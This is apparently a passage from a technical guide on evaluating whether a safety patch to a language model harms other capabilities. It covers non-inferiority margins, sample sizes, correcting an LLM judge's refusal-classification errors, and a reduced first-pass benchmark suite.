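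### Setting the acceptable loss in advance

A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that a patch did no harm. Suppose a patched model scores one point lower on IFEval and 10% of its answers have changed. The standard error is 1.36 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the change, −3.7 to +1.7, includes both zero and a loss of more than three points. A smaller test would produce a wider interval, so researchers who test less are more likely to find no significant difference.

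A non-inferiority test avoids this. Before running the test, the engineer sets a margin, the largest acceptable loss. The patch passes only if the whole confidence interval excludes losses as large as the margin. With a margin of two points, the IFEval result would fail. A result of no change on 1,960 questions, with an interval from −1.4 to +1.4, would pass. Raj's limits of 1, 3 and 5 points worked similarly.

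The margin of acceptable loss has to be set before the results are seen, because otherwise an engineer can look at the interval and pick a margin that it satisfies. The margin should reflect the model's purpose. A hospital, for example, might allow a loss of one point in medical knowledge but five in coding. A patch can pass even if it does measurable harm. An interval from −0.9 to −0.1 shows a real loss, but one well within a two-point margin.

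The formula for n also applies here, with the margin in place of δ. It gives how many questions are needed for a harmless patch to have an 80% chance of passing. With a one-point margin and p = 0.10, that number is 7,840. With the same margin and only 1,500 questions, a harmless patch would pass less than a quarter of the time.

A patch that has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only an 11% chance of passing them all. Raising the chance on each test to 98% raises the overall chance to 82%, but with a two-point margin this requires about 4,000 questions per test, and few existing tests are that long. IFBench has 300 prompts, so a margin of five or six points is more realistic, and the engineer should report that margin instead of saying that instruction following was unaffected.

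### Reducing errors by the judge

Programs can grade most of the proposed tests by checking a number, an option letter, a format or a function call. Tests for over-refusal and sycophancy usually need a language model as judge, and judges can disagree so much that changing the judge reverses a patch's apparent effect. Simple remedies include showing the judge the question as well as the answer and hiding which model wrote the answer. Raj hid both the model and the steering condition from the judge.

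Refusal and safety also need separate scores. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, a check for explicit refusals disagreed with a safety classifier on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful prompts. In 92% of these cases, the classifier rated the answer safe although it contained no recognisable refusal. Such an answer might be a harmless change of subject, a useful warning or nonsense, and each would lead to a different assessment of the patch.

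The most reliable remedy is to have people label a sample of answers. If a judge recognises a share s of real refusals and mistakes a share f of ordinary answers for refusals, then

true refusal rate = (observed rate − f)/(s − f)

Measured refusal rates can be corrected for labeling errors with the standard method for imperfect medical tests. Suppose a grader detects 90% of real refusals (s = 0.9) and wrongly flags 10% of other responses (f = 0.1). If the observed refusal rate on harmless requests rises from 18% to 26% after a patch, the true rate has doubled from 10% to 20%.

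But that conclusion holds only if the judge makes the same mistakes on both models. A patch might add cautious phrases to answers that are otherwise complete, and the judge might misclassify those answers as refusals. If this raised f from 0.10 to 0.19 for the patched model, the observed rate would rise from 18% to 26% even though the model refused no more requests than before. People therefore need to label answers from both models. Labelling about 200 refusals and 200 ordinary answers from each would give standard errors of roughly two percentage points for s and f. For tests in other languages, the labellers must know the language.

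### A smaller first pass

The full suite needs about 23,000 answers per model if it covers five languages and uses 2,000 questions from each of the largest benchmarks. Testing the patched model and four comparison models would take more than 100,000 answers, not counting repeats at other patch strengths.

Kübler and colleagues suggest one way to save computing time. They ran a model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness and found that it always got 5,604 of the 12,032 questions right or always got them wrong. Dropping these questions nearly halved the test but kept 86% of the answers that changed in one compressed model and 89% in another. The method is riskier for safety patches, because a new refusal can replace an answer the model always got right, and the shortened test leaves out those questions. An engineer could keep a random tenth of those questions as a safeguard.

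A first pass can instead look only for large losses:

| Test | Prompts | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 500 | Accuracy and unfinished answers |
| MMLU-Pro | 500 | Accuracy and ECE |
| IFBench | 300 | Constraints met |
| FalseReject | 500 | Harmless requests answered |
| RULER at 16,000 tokens, including a task harder than finding one needle | 200 | Correct answers |
| MGSM in the weakest language that users need | 250 | Accuracy and language of the reply |
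| Open-ended prompts | 50 | A person reads every answer |

The suite requires 2,300 answers per model. Running it on the unpatched model, the patched model and the patched model at 1.5λ takes 6,900 answers in total. If 10% of answers change, a 500-question test can detect a loss of about four points. That would reveal a collapse in written mathematics or a 25-point drop in long-context retrieval, but not a loss of one or two points.

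A large loss at this stage is a reason to weaken or rebuild the patch before running more tests. A patch that passes should go on to the full suite, with new questions replacing any the engineer used to adjust λ.
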